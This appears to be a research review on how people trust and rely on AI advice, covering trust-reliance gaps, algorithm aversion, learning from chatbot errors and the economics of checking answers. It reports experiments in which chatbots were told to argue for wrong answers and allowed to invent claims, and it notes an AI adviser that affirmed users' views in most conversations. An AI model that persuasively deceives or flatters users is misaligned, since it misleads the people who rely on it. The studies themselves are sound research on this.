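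A correlation between averages measures how closely they follow a line, but the size of trust's effect depends on how steep the line is. Here the effect was considerable. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. This is good evidence that trust affects reliance, especially as the participants stated their trust before they made the decision. But doctors with low trust still switched to about a third of the correct diagnoses they had at first disagreed with.

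The pooled figures also combine comparisons between trusting and distrustful people, as in the fact-checking experiment, with comparisons between the same person's more and less trusting moments. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that someone with generally low trust supplies more of the low-trust cases, so pooling cannot separate the two. They also tried to estimate participants' trust from the course of the interactions, but neither simple rules nor trained models accurately identified moments of high and low trust. The task would have been much easier if individual decisions had followed trust as closely as the averages did.

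### General attitudes and particular acts

Attitudes often predict behaviour badly. In the 1970s, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an act well only if researchers measure both at the same level of detail, including the act's target, context and time. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, so the argument applies to trust too.

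A man who tells a pollster that he does not trust AI may be thinking of deepfakes, job losses or a chatbot that once invented a reference, because the question mentions no task, product or occasion. When his throat hurts on a Sunday night, he follows a chatbot's advice to wait a day before calling a doctor. His decision depends on how bad the pain is, whether the advice sounds sensible and whether a doctor's surgery is open. His general attitude to AI plays at most a small part.

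Kopka and colleagues' comparison of trust questionnaires fits this account. Switching correlated at 0.35 with trust in the particular advice, 0.24 with trust in the system and 0.07 with the tendency to trust technology. With only 146 people, the difference between the first two correlations could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last is too large for that. Srinivasan and Thomason also cite earlier research in which people's propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

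However, the more closely a question describes the act of relying on AI, the less it explains that act, even though it predicts it better. One item in the health questionnaire is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and participants answered it minutes after deciding whether to rely on that advice. The figure of 0.35 may therefore partly reflect the overlap in wording.

Ajzen and Fishbein also argued that general attitudes predict general patterns of behaviour better than single acts, because the peculiarities of each occasion average out over many. This would explain why trust and overall use go together. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.44 between trust in AI and how often people said they used generative AI (tools that produce text or images). Both measures are self-reported, which may inflate the correlation, and frequent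 use can raise trust as well as result from it. Still, a poll about trust in AI is probably a better guide to how much someone will use chatbots over a year than to whether they will follow the next answer.

### Higher trust with no change in behaviour

People can also rate an adviser highly without acting any differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found this in an experiment with real money, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They told participants that they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, participants discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant or not at all. After exclusions, the experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

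Participants rated the AI advisers 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, which puts the typical AI adviser above about 82 per cent of the human ones. Participants also found the AI's advice more convincing. Yet they gave about £26 on average after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

The experiment could not show that trust has no influence on behaviour when money is at stake. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans, so donations would have been nearly the same with either kind of adviser even if everyone had followed the suggestion exactly. It is also hard to tell whether participants relied on an adviser who affirmed what they wanted to do. The AI did this in 87 per cent of conversations and human advisers in 47 per cent,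 and both challenged people very rarely, if at all.

The experiment would have been a sharper test if the researchers had told some AI advisers to argue for giving the full £97 to charity. It could then have shown whether their higher ratings gave them more influence than human advisers making the same case. When asked directly how it would divide the money, the model gave the full amount to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it moved towards the user's own view. The result shows that people may trust an AI more than a person partly because it agrees with them. In both groups, people who found their adviser more agreeable also found the adviser less manipulative.

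### When trust and reliance change by different amounts

The correlations so far mostly compare people at one moment. Other experiments vary the quality of the advice and measure how trust and reliance change. In *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?*, Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021) gave algorithmic advice to 156 people and found that participants trusted incorrect advice less but still changed their answers in its direction. The researchers call this a paradoxical gap between stated trust and behaviour.

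It can be reasonable to distrust an adviser and still give its advice a weight of 0.3 if it is right often enough, even though this means moving some way towards its wrong answers. It would be inconsistent to lose trust and go on giving the advice the same weight as before. In another part of the experiment, telling people how accurate the system was raised both trust and reliance among those who received incorrect advice, and lowered both among those who received correct advice. Trust and reliance moved together in that part, though in an unhelpful direction.

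*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found two in which reliance fell less than reported trust, one when the AI made errors and the other when the researchers raised the stakes. Most of the six did not measure behaviour after an error, so they give little support for a general rule. Patton and Wickens had more evidence, from experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. If the same holds when reliability falls, surveys of trust will exaggerate how much people's behaviour changes after an AI system gets worse.

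Stated trust and reliance are hard to compare because a point on a rating scale and a percentage of decisions have no common unit. Behaviour changed more than trust did in Holland, Perry and Neyedli's (2024) *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, in which participants identified colours with an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent during the task for one group and fell from 100 to 50 for the other. The groups did not differ in trust at any point, yet their dependence followed the aid's reliability. Perhaps people could see when the aid had the colour wrong, and adjusted case by case without revising their general opinion of it.

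Some conditions can push trust and reliance in opposite directions. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists task difficulty alongside trust, accuracy and past experience as influences on how much people depend on automation that is always present. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how an aid can lose people's trust on hard cases, where it makes more errors, if they notice those errors. But hard cases also make people doubt their own judgement, so they rely on the aid more, sometimes even when they would do better alone. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon compared such reliance to clinging to a concrete life preserver.

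## How users learn, or fail to learn, from an AI system's errors

Experience could in principle correct both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. A person who acts on a chatbot's answer and finds out whether it was right might then rely on the chatbot a little more or a little less the next time. If this worked well, people's general opinion of AI would matter little, because sceptics and enthusiasts alike would learn when a chatbot is dependable. But learning this way requires feedback on whether answers were correct, which experimenters can give within seconds and people often don't get in ordinary life.

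### Where the loop breaks

Some questions never get a definite answer, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give history, politics and personal relationships as examples. A man who apologises to a friend on a chatbot's advice will see how the friend responds, but not what would have happened without the apology. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, make a similar point about hiring. An employer who rejects an applicant on an algorithm's advice cannot observe how that applicant would have performed, and so notices the algorithm's mistakes only when a recruit it recommended turns out badly.

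Users learn of other outcomes too late to change the behaviour that led to them. Advice about diet, savings or a career may take years to prove wrong, and by then the user may have asked hundreds of other questions. Peter Vandermeersch had published 53 pieces by the time NRC checked his quotes.

An outcome can also have many causes. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to write job applications and thinks it equally likely that it writes them well or badly. Good applications get an interview 30 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent, because most of the decision depends on other things. After four rejections, Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicted what happened, gives the probability that the chatbot writes well:

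0.7⁴ / (0.7⁴ + 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.37

Four failures have lowered her confidence that the source is good only from 50 to 37 per cent. If the outcomes were clear-cut, four wrong answers would lower it to about 0.2 per cent, assuming a good source is right 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 50 per cent.

Even when evidence of an error appears immediately, users do not learn from it if they blame the failure on something else. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes a participant who asked ChatGPT how to do something in a software application. ChatGPT directed the participant to a "Zigzag" menu option that did not exist, but the participant continued to trust ChatGPT. A user in that position may well conclude that they looked in the wrong place.

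People may even become more confident when they don't see how an AI system's advice turns out, since an untested plan can feel like a success if it looks complete. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports two studies in which people planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In one, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 participants would see advice from an AI system. Those who saw it became more confident in both the AI's information and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from the AI's plans, and participants who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but missed key information.

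### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people adjust to a chatbot's accuracy over several conversations. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and students rated their confidence in their choice from 0 to 100 per cent. For one question, they had to decide whether a billiard ball or a model Earth of the same size would have the smoother surface.

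Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told it to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowed it to make things up. The conversations lasted just over a minute on average. After each one, the student answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. The researchers randomly gave each student an adviser that was right in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the student's original answer. Ninety-five per cent of students switched to its answer if it had been right every time, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had never been right.

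Students did learn from the feedback. During the first four conversations, the always-wrong adviser won 56 per cent of its disagreements at the start and 35 per cent by the end. Its success probably rose again in the fifth because that conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of. People who are unsure often change their minds anyway, so the researchers estimated how many would switch by chance:

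chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

By chance, a student with no confidence in an answer would switch half the time, and a student certain of it would never switch. Average confidence in the final question was 21 per cent, which gives a chance rate of about 40 per cent. Students switched to the always-wrong adviser's answer about 21 percentage points more often than that, although a good learner would have switched less often than chance. If a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the student can pick the other answer, which in the fifth conversation was the student's own.

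The students rated their likelihood of following this adviser's recommendations in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for the half-right adviser and 4.1 for the always-right one. This is close to a pure case of low trust with high reliance. But they gave these ratings after also seeing the correct answer to the fifth question, so some may have trusted the adviser more when they switched. The three advisers also ranked in the same order by rating as by switch rate, so stated trust still indicated which adviser people would follow most.

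Students were less sure why the adviser had been wrong. They rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and an instruction to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely. The reason matters because checking only the hard answers may be enough with an adviser that makes honest mistakes, but not with one that is trying to deceive them.

### The same conversations without feedback

In Experiment 2, another 128 students did the same task but never saw the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, 90 per cent switched to the always-right adviser's answer, 88 per cent to the half-right adviser's and 89 per cent to the always-wrong adviser's.

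When these students disagreed with the adviser in the first four conversations, they adopted 83 per cent of the always-right adviser's answers but only 53 per cent of the always-wrong adviser's. They also estimated afterwards that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes. But they treated its next answer as if the adviser had no track record. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. On this account, a person can reject several of a chatbot's answers and still approach the next one with an open mind, because nobody has settled who was right.

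The first two experiments took place at different times, and students had hardly any opinion on the final questions. To fix both problems, the researchers in Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made each student's final question the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, an average of 95 per cent. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

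With feedback, 67 per cent of students gave up their correct answer when the adviser had always been right, and 21 per cent did so when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The 21 per cent was not significantly above the chance rate of about 3 per cent, but each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment does not show that the always-wrong adviser had lost all its influence.

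Feedback could also make students easier to mislead. Of the students who had seen the adviser proved right four times, 67 per cent were misled on the fifth question, compared with 38 per cent of those who had seen no results. It is reasonable to rely on a source with a good record, but that record makes the source's rare errors more persuasive.

### Static hints and human advisers

Half of the students in Experiment 3 had no conversation with the chatbot and instead saw a hint, a message that read "The correct answer is" and named one of the two options. This is a more direct test of deference, because the hint gave no reasons to assess. Overall, 17 per cent switched after a hint and 42 per cent after a conversation. Much of the chatbot's influence therefore came from what it said beyond the answer itself. Feedback also affected how students responded to hints. With feedback, 25 per cent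 followed a source that had always been right and 6 per cent followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent of the time. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with the chatbot ended up with its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for people who disagreed with a human.

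This gap does not show that people prefer advice labelled as AI, because nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and 53 per cent of those who had talked to a human thought it was an AI. The human advisers were also not experts, and in 48 per cent of conversations they had to argue against their own answer. A doctor or an engineer might have done much better.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Average confidence before final conversation | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: never right |
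|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | Static hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | Static hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

The chatbot gained more from a good record than the humans did. Jones and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People may expect software to behave more consistently than a person, and so give its record more weight. Or human advisers may have gained less from being right because they explained their answers poorly. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5.

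### How far the results apply to ordinary use

The advisers in these experiments were instructed to persuade, and in the last conversation they always disagreed with the person. An ordinary chatbot does not usually try to defend a wrong answer. Its mistakes may be easier to resist if it argues less forcefully, or harder to notice when they appear among many correct statements.

The choice of questions probably matters more, because it gave people good reason to listen to someone else. The researchers picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and students in the first experiment scored 49 per cent, about the same as chance. Across the experiments, people were wrong 45 per cent of the time even when they were at least 90 per cent confident in their answers.

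The design also removed a clue that people normally have. Earlier studies found that people can judge a human adviser without feedback, partly by noticing whether the adviser agrees with them on things they know. This works if the answers they feel sure of are mostly right. Here, half of the answers chosen for the first four conversations were wrong, and every adviser agreed with the student in two of the four, whatever its accuracy. A nurse who asks a chatbot about nursing would notice its errors more easily. Experiments 2 and 3 therefore show what happens when people have neither feedback nor much knowledge of the subject. This may still describe much chatbot use, since people mostly ask about things they don't know.

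The participants who received no feedback were all students, so it is unclear how well their result applies to other adults. Participants earned no money for correct answers, and the study lasted a single session. People who stood to lose money, or who used the same chatbot for months, might have learned more.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older research seems to give two opposite accounts of how people treat machine advice. One comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants predicted how well business students would perform, and chose whether to tie a bonus to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. Before choosing, some watched the model forecast 15 cases and saw the true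 results, some made forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither.

People who had seen the model make forecasts chose it less often, even though it was more accurate than they were. Their confidence in it averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw that the model's were more accurate, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

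High expectations may be part of the reason. In a study that involved ranking American states by air passengers, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right. The resulting aversion was not always large. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

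Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they call algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and then let them revise their guesses. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Because only the label differed, the 15-point difference measures how much more they relied on advice attributed to an algorithm.

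In another of their experiments, which reused the air-passenger task, 88 per cent of participants chose to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, and 66 per cent chose the algorithm's over their own. Expertise reduced the effect. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm.

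Whether participants saw the algorithm make mistakes can explain why the two results differ. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had no information about the algorithm's record. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform also either preferred it or were indifferent. So people may begin with a favourable view of an algorithm and lose it when they watch it fail. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites other researchers' rival explanation that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. This explanation does not fit the air-passenger task well, since participants in both sets of studies had their own bonus at stake.

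Not everyone starts out preferring algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not.

The experiment with GPT-5 and human advisers is a rough test of whether the reconciliation applies to chatbots. In the first conversation, advisers that were right half the time won 74 per cent of disagreements if they were chatbots and 50 per cent if they were human. By the last conversation, the figures were 55 and 45 per cent. The chatbots lost more influence through their mistakes, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but they started far enough ahead to finish above the humans.

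People may also have abandoned the statistical model but kept listening to the chatbot because they faced different kinds of decisions. In the 2015 study, business students had to choose in advance whose forecasts would count for ten cases. People in the chatbot experiments decided one question at a time, after hearing an argument. Someone who has decided never to rely on AI has made a choice in advance, as the students did, but still has to decide whether to accept a chatbot's next answer.

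Chatbot users can also change the output, which the 2015 participants could not do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A person who can correct a chatbot's draft may therefore keep using the chatbot after an error that would have made them reject a forecast they couldn't change.

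### Recovery after an error

Many people say noticing errors has not changed their trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Forty-nine per cent said their trust was unchanged, 20 per cent reported a minor fall and 31 per cent a significant one. Only six participants (3 per cent) expressed trust without reservation, so those whose trust was unchanged did not necessarily trust AI blindly. Some had learned to limit their trust to certain subjects, and one would "never trust ChatGPT" on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge. These are self-reports, however, and some participants first heard of hallucinations in the survey itself.

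People who do react to an AI's errors may react too strongly to the latest one. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback generally raised trust over time when the system was accurate. But trust fell immediately after the AI did worse than the person would have done alone, and this drop was associated with less accurate answers on the next task. A single error is weak evidence that a source is unreliable, because even a source that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 41 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in five answers (1 − 0.9⁵).

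A poor start can do more lasting damage to trust. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, people identified colours over 300 trials with help from an automated aid. Their trust in the aid fell when its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent, but increased when its reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent. In the similar experiment by Holland and colleagues, dependence followed the aid's reliability even though trust did not, so people may start relying on an improved system again before they say they trust it. If chatbot users behave the same way, some of the distrust that pollsters record could date from earlier, worse versions of the products people now use.

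Apologising for an error restores only some of people's trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot deliberately failed at a construction-style task and then apologised. People's ratings of its communication recovered strongly, but their trust in its competence recovered only in part, and after as few as two errors they were less willing to give it tasks again. Trust recovered better when the robot delivered things than when it gave information. People could watch the robot find its way and pick up the object during a delivery, but they can't always tell when information is wrong.

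## Why people accept answers they could check

People can often check an AI system's answer before acting on it, by opening the source, redoing a sum or asking someone who knows. Vandermeersch could have compared each quote with the report it came from. Many people skip such checks even when they doubt the system, and sometimes they are right to, because checking takes time and the answer may well be correct.

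### When a check is worth the trouble

Let p be the chance, as the user sees it, that an answer is right. L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d is the chance that a check would catch an error, and c is the cost of checking. A check prevents the loss only if the answer is wrong and the check catches the error, so it pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

This gives a threshold for trust. Checking pays only when

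p < 1 − c / (d × L)

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot how to set up a spreadsheet. A wrong answer would waste 30 minutes. A check takes 10 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, so it saves an average of 24 minutes when the answer is wrong. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the worker thinks the answer is less than about 58 per cent likely to be right (1 − 10/24). At 90 per cent, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average. At 70 per cent it saves 7.2 minutes, which is still less than the 10 minutes it takes. The worker's trust can fall from 90 to 70 per cent without making a check worthwhile.

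If an AI gets 70 of 100 answers right and each error takes 30 minutes to fix, a worker who never checks loses 900 minutes. A worwho takes 10 minutes to check each answer, and still misses six errors, loses 1,180 minutes. The worker who never checks saves time, and could still truthfully tell a pollster that AI is right only some of the time.

A change in how long a check takes, or in how much time an error would waste, can matter more than a change in trust. If a check took 2 minutes, the threshold would rise to 92 per cent, and the worker would check even at 90 per cent trust. If instead an error would waste five hours, the threshold would be 96 per cent. Trust still matters, because thresholds differ between people and tasks. When trust falls from 90 to 70 per cent, everyone whose threshold lies between those figures has a reason to start checking.

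Researchers have built similar trade-offs into formal models. *PA-User* (2026) simulates how people handle AI-generated content and adds the option of discarding an answer. The simulated user accepts, checks or discards each answer depending on trust, the stakes and how much effort is left, and each check uses up some of that effort. The stakes are 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday questions. If the stakes were zero for every subject, the simulated user would accept every answer.

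*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) presents an economic model in which checking partly substitutes for accuracy. In its worked example, a false answer causes a loss of 1.5 units for some users and 10 for others. If fewer than about 26 per cent of users face the larger loss, it is better to buy a cheap AI model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time and check its output more. Above that share, it is better to buy a more expensive model that is wrong 13 per cent of the time. Choosing a source known to make more errors can therefore be sensible, provided someone does the extra checking.

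### What the calculation leaves out

A user who misjudges p may skip checks that would save time. If the office worker never checks because they believe 90 per cent of answers are right, when only half are, they will spend 1,500 minutes over 100 answers, compared with 1,300 if they always checked. People often cannot correct such a belief because they get little feedback on the answers they act on.

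A user may also count only their own losses. If the worker puts the chatbot's answer into a guide for 20 colleagues and it is wrong, each colleague will lose 30 minutes. The total loss of 600 minutes raises the threshold to 98 per cent, but a worker who considers only their own 30 minutes will still not check at 70 per cent. Vandermeersch's readers and the people he misquoted bore some of the harm from his errors, as judges do when lawyers file citations that a chatbot invented.

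The work of checking can also fall on others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader must reconstruct it to verify it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that software teams that accept code without examining it gradually stop understanding their own systems, and notice only when they need that understanding.

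People who need practice can learn less by accepting an answer, even when it is right. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. A student who considers only the risk of a wrong answer will overlook this loss.

Many people may never consider whether an answer is worth checking. Doing so every time would take effort, so a general habit of accepting answers can be reasonable. But the habit can be risky when someone forms it on recipes and film plots and then applies it to a contract. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand their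 coursework. Experience with the tools did not protect them. The survey cannot show which came first, since students who dislike reflection may also take to AI more readily.

Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described how the habit of not checking AI's work can sustain itself. They had stopped evaluating what AI produced, and one who used it for unfamiliar parts of a project found it "difficult to know" whether it was on the right track. In terms of the formula, relying on AI had led them into work where their checks were slower and caught fewer errors. Checking was then worthwhile less often, even though the risk of error may have been higher.

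### Three experiments with an optional chatbot

If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, they should catch more errors when they have more to lose from them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In these questions, a wrong answer tends to come to mind before the right one. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking takes seconds, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

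Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could use it opened it for just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of questions that participants answered correctly in each experiment. The second experiment's figures with AI include only people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

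| Experiment | Condition | Without AI | AI gave right answer | AI gave wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| 2 | No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per question | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| 3 | No payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | Payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The 80 per cent figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so the figure measures how often they agreed with the chatbot, not how often it changed their answers. Many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway, and participants without the chatbot got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. If the people who consulted it would have done about as well alone, its wrong answers replaced correct ones in roughly a quarter of cases.

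Accepting those answers may also have been reasonable. The first two experiments offered no bonus for accuracy, so L was close to zero. Participants also had little reason to expect a well-known chatbot to fail half the time on short puzzles.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92 per cent, compared with 88), so they were more selective and not just more suspicious.

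The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it cannot separate their effects. Payment raises L, while feedback lowers p by showing people that the chatbot is often wrong. The extra effort also did not go mainly into checking the chatbot, since payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points when people worked alone and by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong.

In the second experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often with a 30-second limit (72 per cent) as without one (75 per cent), even though time spent checking should leave less for the answer under a limit. The limit lowered accuracy whether or not people used the chatbot. When the chatbot was right, its advice more than made up for the lost time. Frequent users got 71 per cent of those questions right under the limit, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone.

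In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher. With an average acceptance rate of 80 per cent, this implies that someone whose trust was one standard deviation below average would still have accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Participants rated their trust only after the task, so this result needs the same caution as the fact-checking and health-advice studies.

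### What "cognitive surrender" adds to saving effort

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answers as their own with minimal scrutiny, which they call cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task but stays in charge of the reasoning. For example, someone who splits a restaurant bill with a calculator still decides what to divide by what, and will notice if each share comes to more than the whole bill. If they instead photograph the bill and pay whatever a chatbot suggests, they hand over that judgement too.

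Surrender is much the same behaviour as deference, but Shaw and Nave also propose an explanation of what causes surrender. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, which steps in when something seems wrong. Shaw and Nave add AI as an external "System 3". They argue that its fluent, confident answers weaken the doubt that would normally trigger System 2. People may then defer without noticing, unlike someone who knowingly takes a risk by skipping a check to save time.

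The evidence on confidence gives this account some support. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77 per cent confident in their answers on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Average accuracy was also higher with the chatbot, at about 51 per cent compared with 46, but that justified only part of the 12-point difference in confidence.

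An older concept, automation bias, overlaps with surrender. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term for people's tendency to let an automated aid replace their own search for information. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning that the other instruments contradict. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when someone who reads only a chatbot's summary misses a warning in the full report. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias describes particular errors, while surrender is a broader disposition to stop deliberating.

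Shaw and Nave inferred from participants' answers that people had stopped deliberating, but their experiments do not establish this. When someone consulted a faulty chatbot, the researchers classified the case as surrender if the person followed its answer (73 per cent of cases) and as offloading if the person rejected it and got the question right (20 per cent). A participant who worked carefully through the chatbot's explanation and made the same mistake would therefore count as surrendering, and someone who copied a correct answer without reading the question would fall into neither category.

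The theory also builds on the two-system approach, which is disputed. Sherman and Klein (2023), psychologists at the University of California, Davis, argue that this approach unnecessarily limits theories of how people think, and that researchers must test whether a given process has the features of either system. Adding a third system does not answer that objection. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, reports their view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Seven puzzles in a single session cannot support such a broad claim. Shaw and Nave accept that their task captures only one kind of thinking and that repeated use might change the results. They also write that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system may be the best choice.

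### When people could decline to answer

People who cannot check an answer may still be able to decline to use it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a language model that got almost all the questions wrong, so that following its advice could not be mistaken for sensible delegation. Several stronger models answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments measure how people react to bad advice, not how often chatbots give it.

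In the first experiment, which had no payments, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask it for advice declined 6 per cent. In the second, also without payments, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The other three experiments tested the effect of payments without feedback. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

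In the first experiment with money, people who could win or lose it asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions and got 17 per cent right, compared with 5.4 questions and 10 per cent for those who could not. Higher stakes reduced reliance even without feedback, as the threshold predicts. But people with AI declined only 2 per cent of the questions. People who faced the same stakes without AI declined 21 per cent and got 33 per cent right.

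Under these payments, answering made sense only for people who were at least 50 per cent likely to be right. With money at stake, people who had AI reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100, so answering was consistent with their beliefs, but their confidence was mistaken. Weak incentives may explain part of the result, since nobody could lose more than 60 cents. When the researchers reminded another group of the stakes before every question, the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer rose from 2 to 8 per cent.

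In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Participants declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions when no money was at stake and 7 per cent when it was. The AI's answer could therefore displace "I don't know" even when people had not chosen to consult it.

### Checking outside the laboratory

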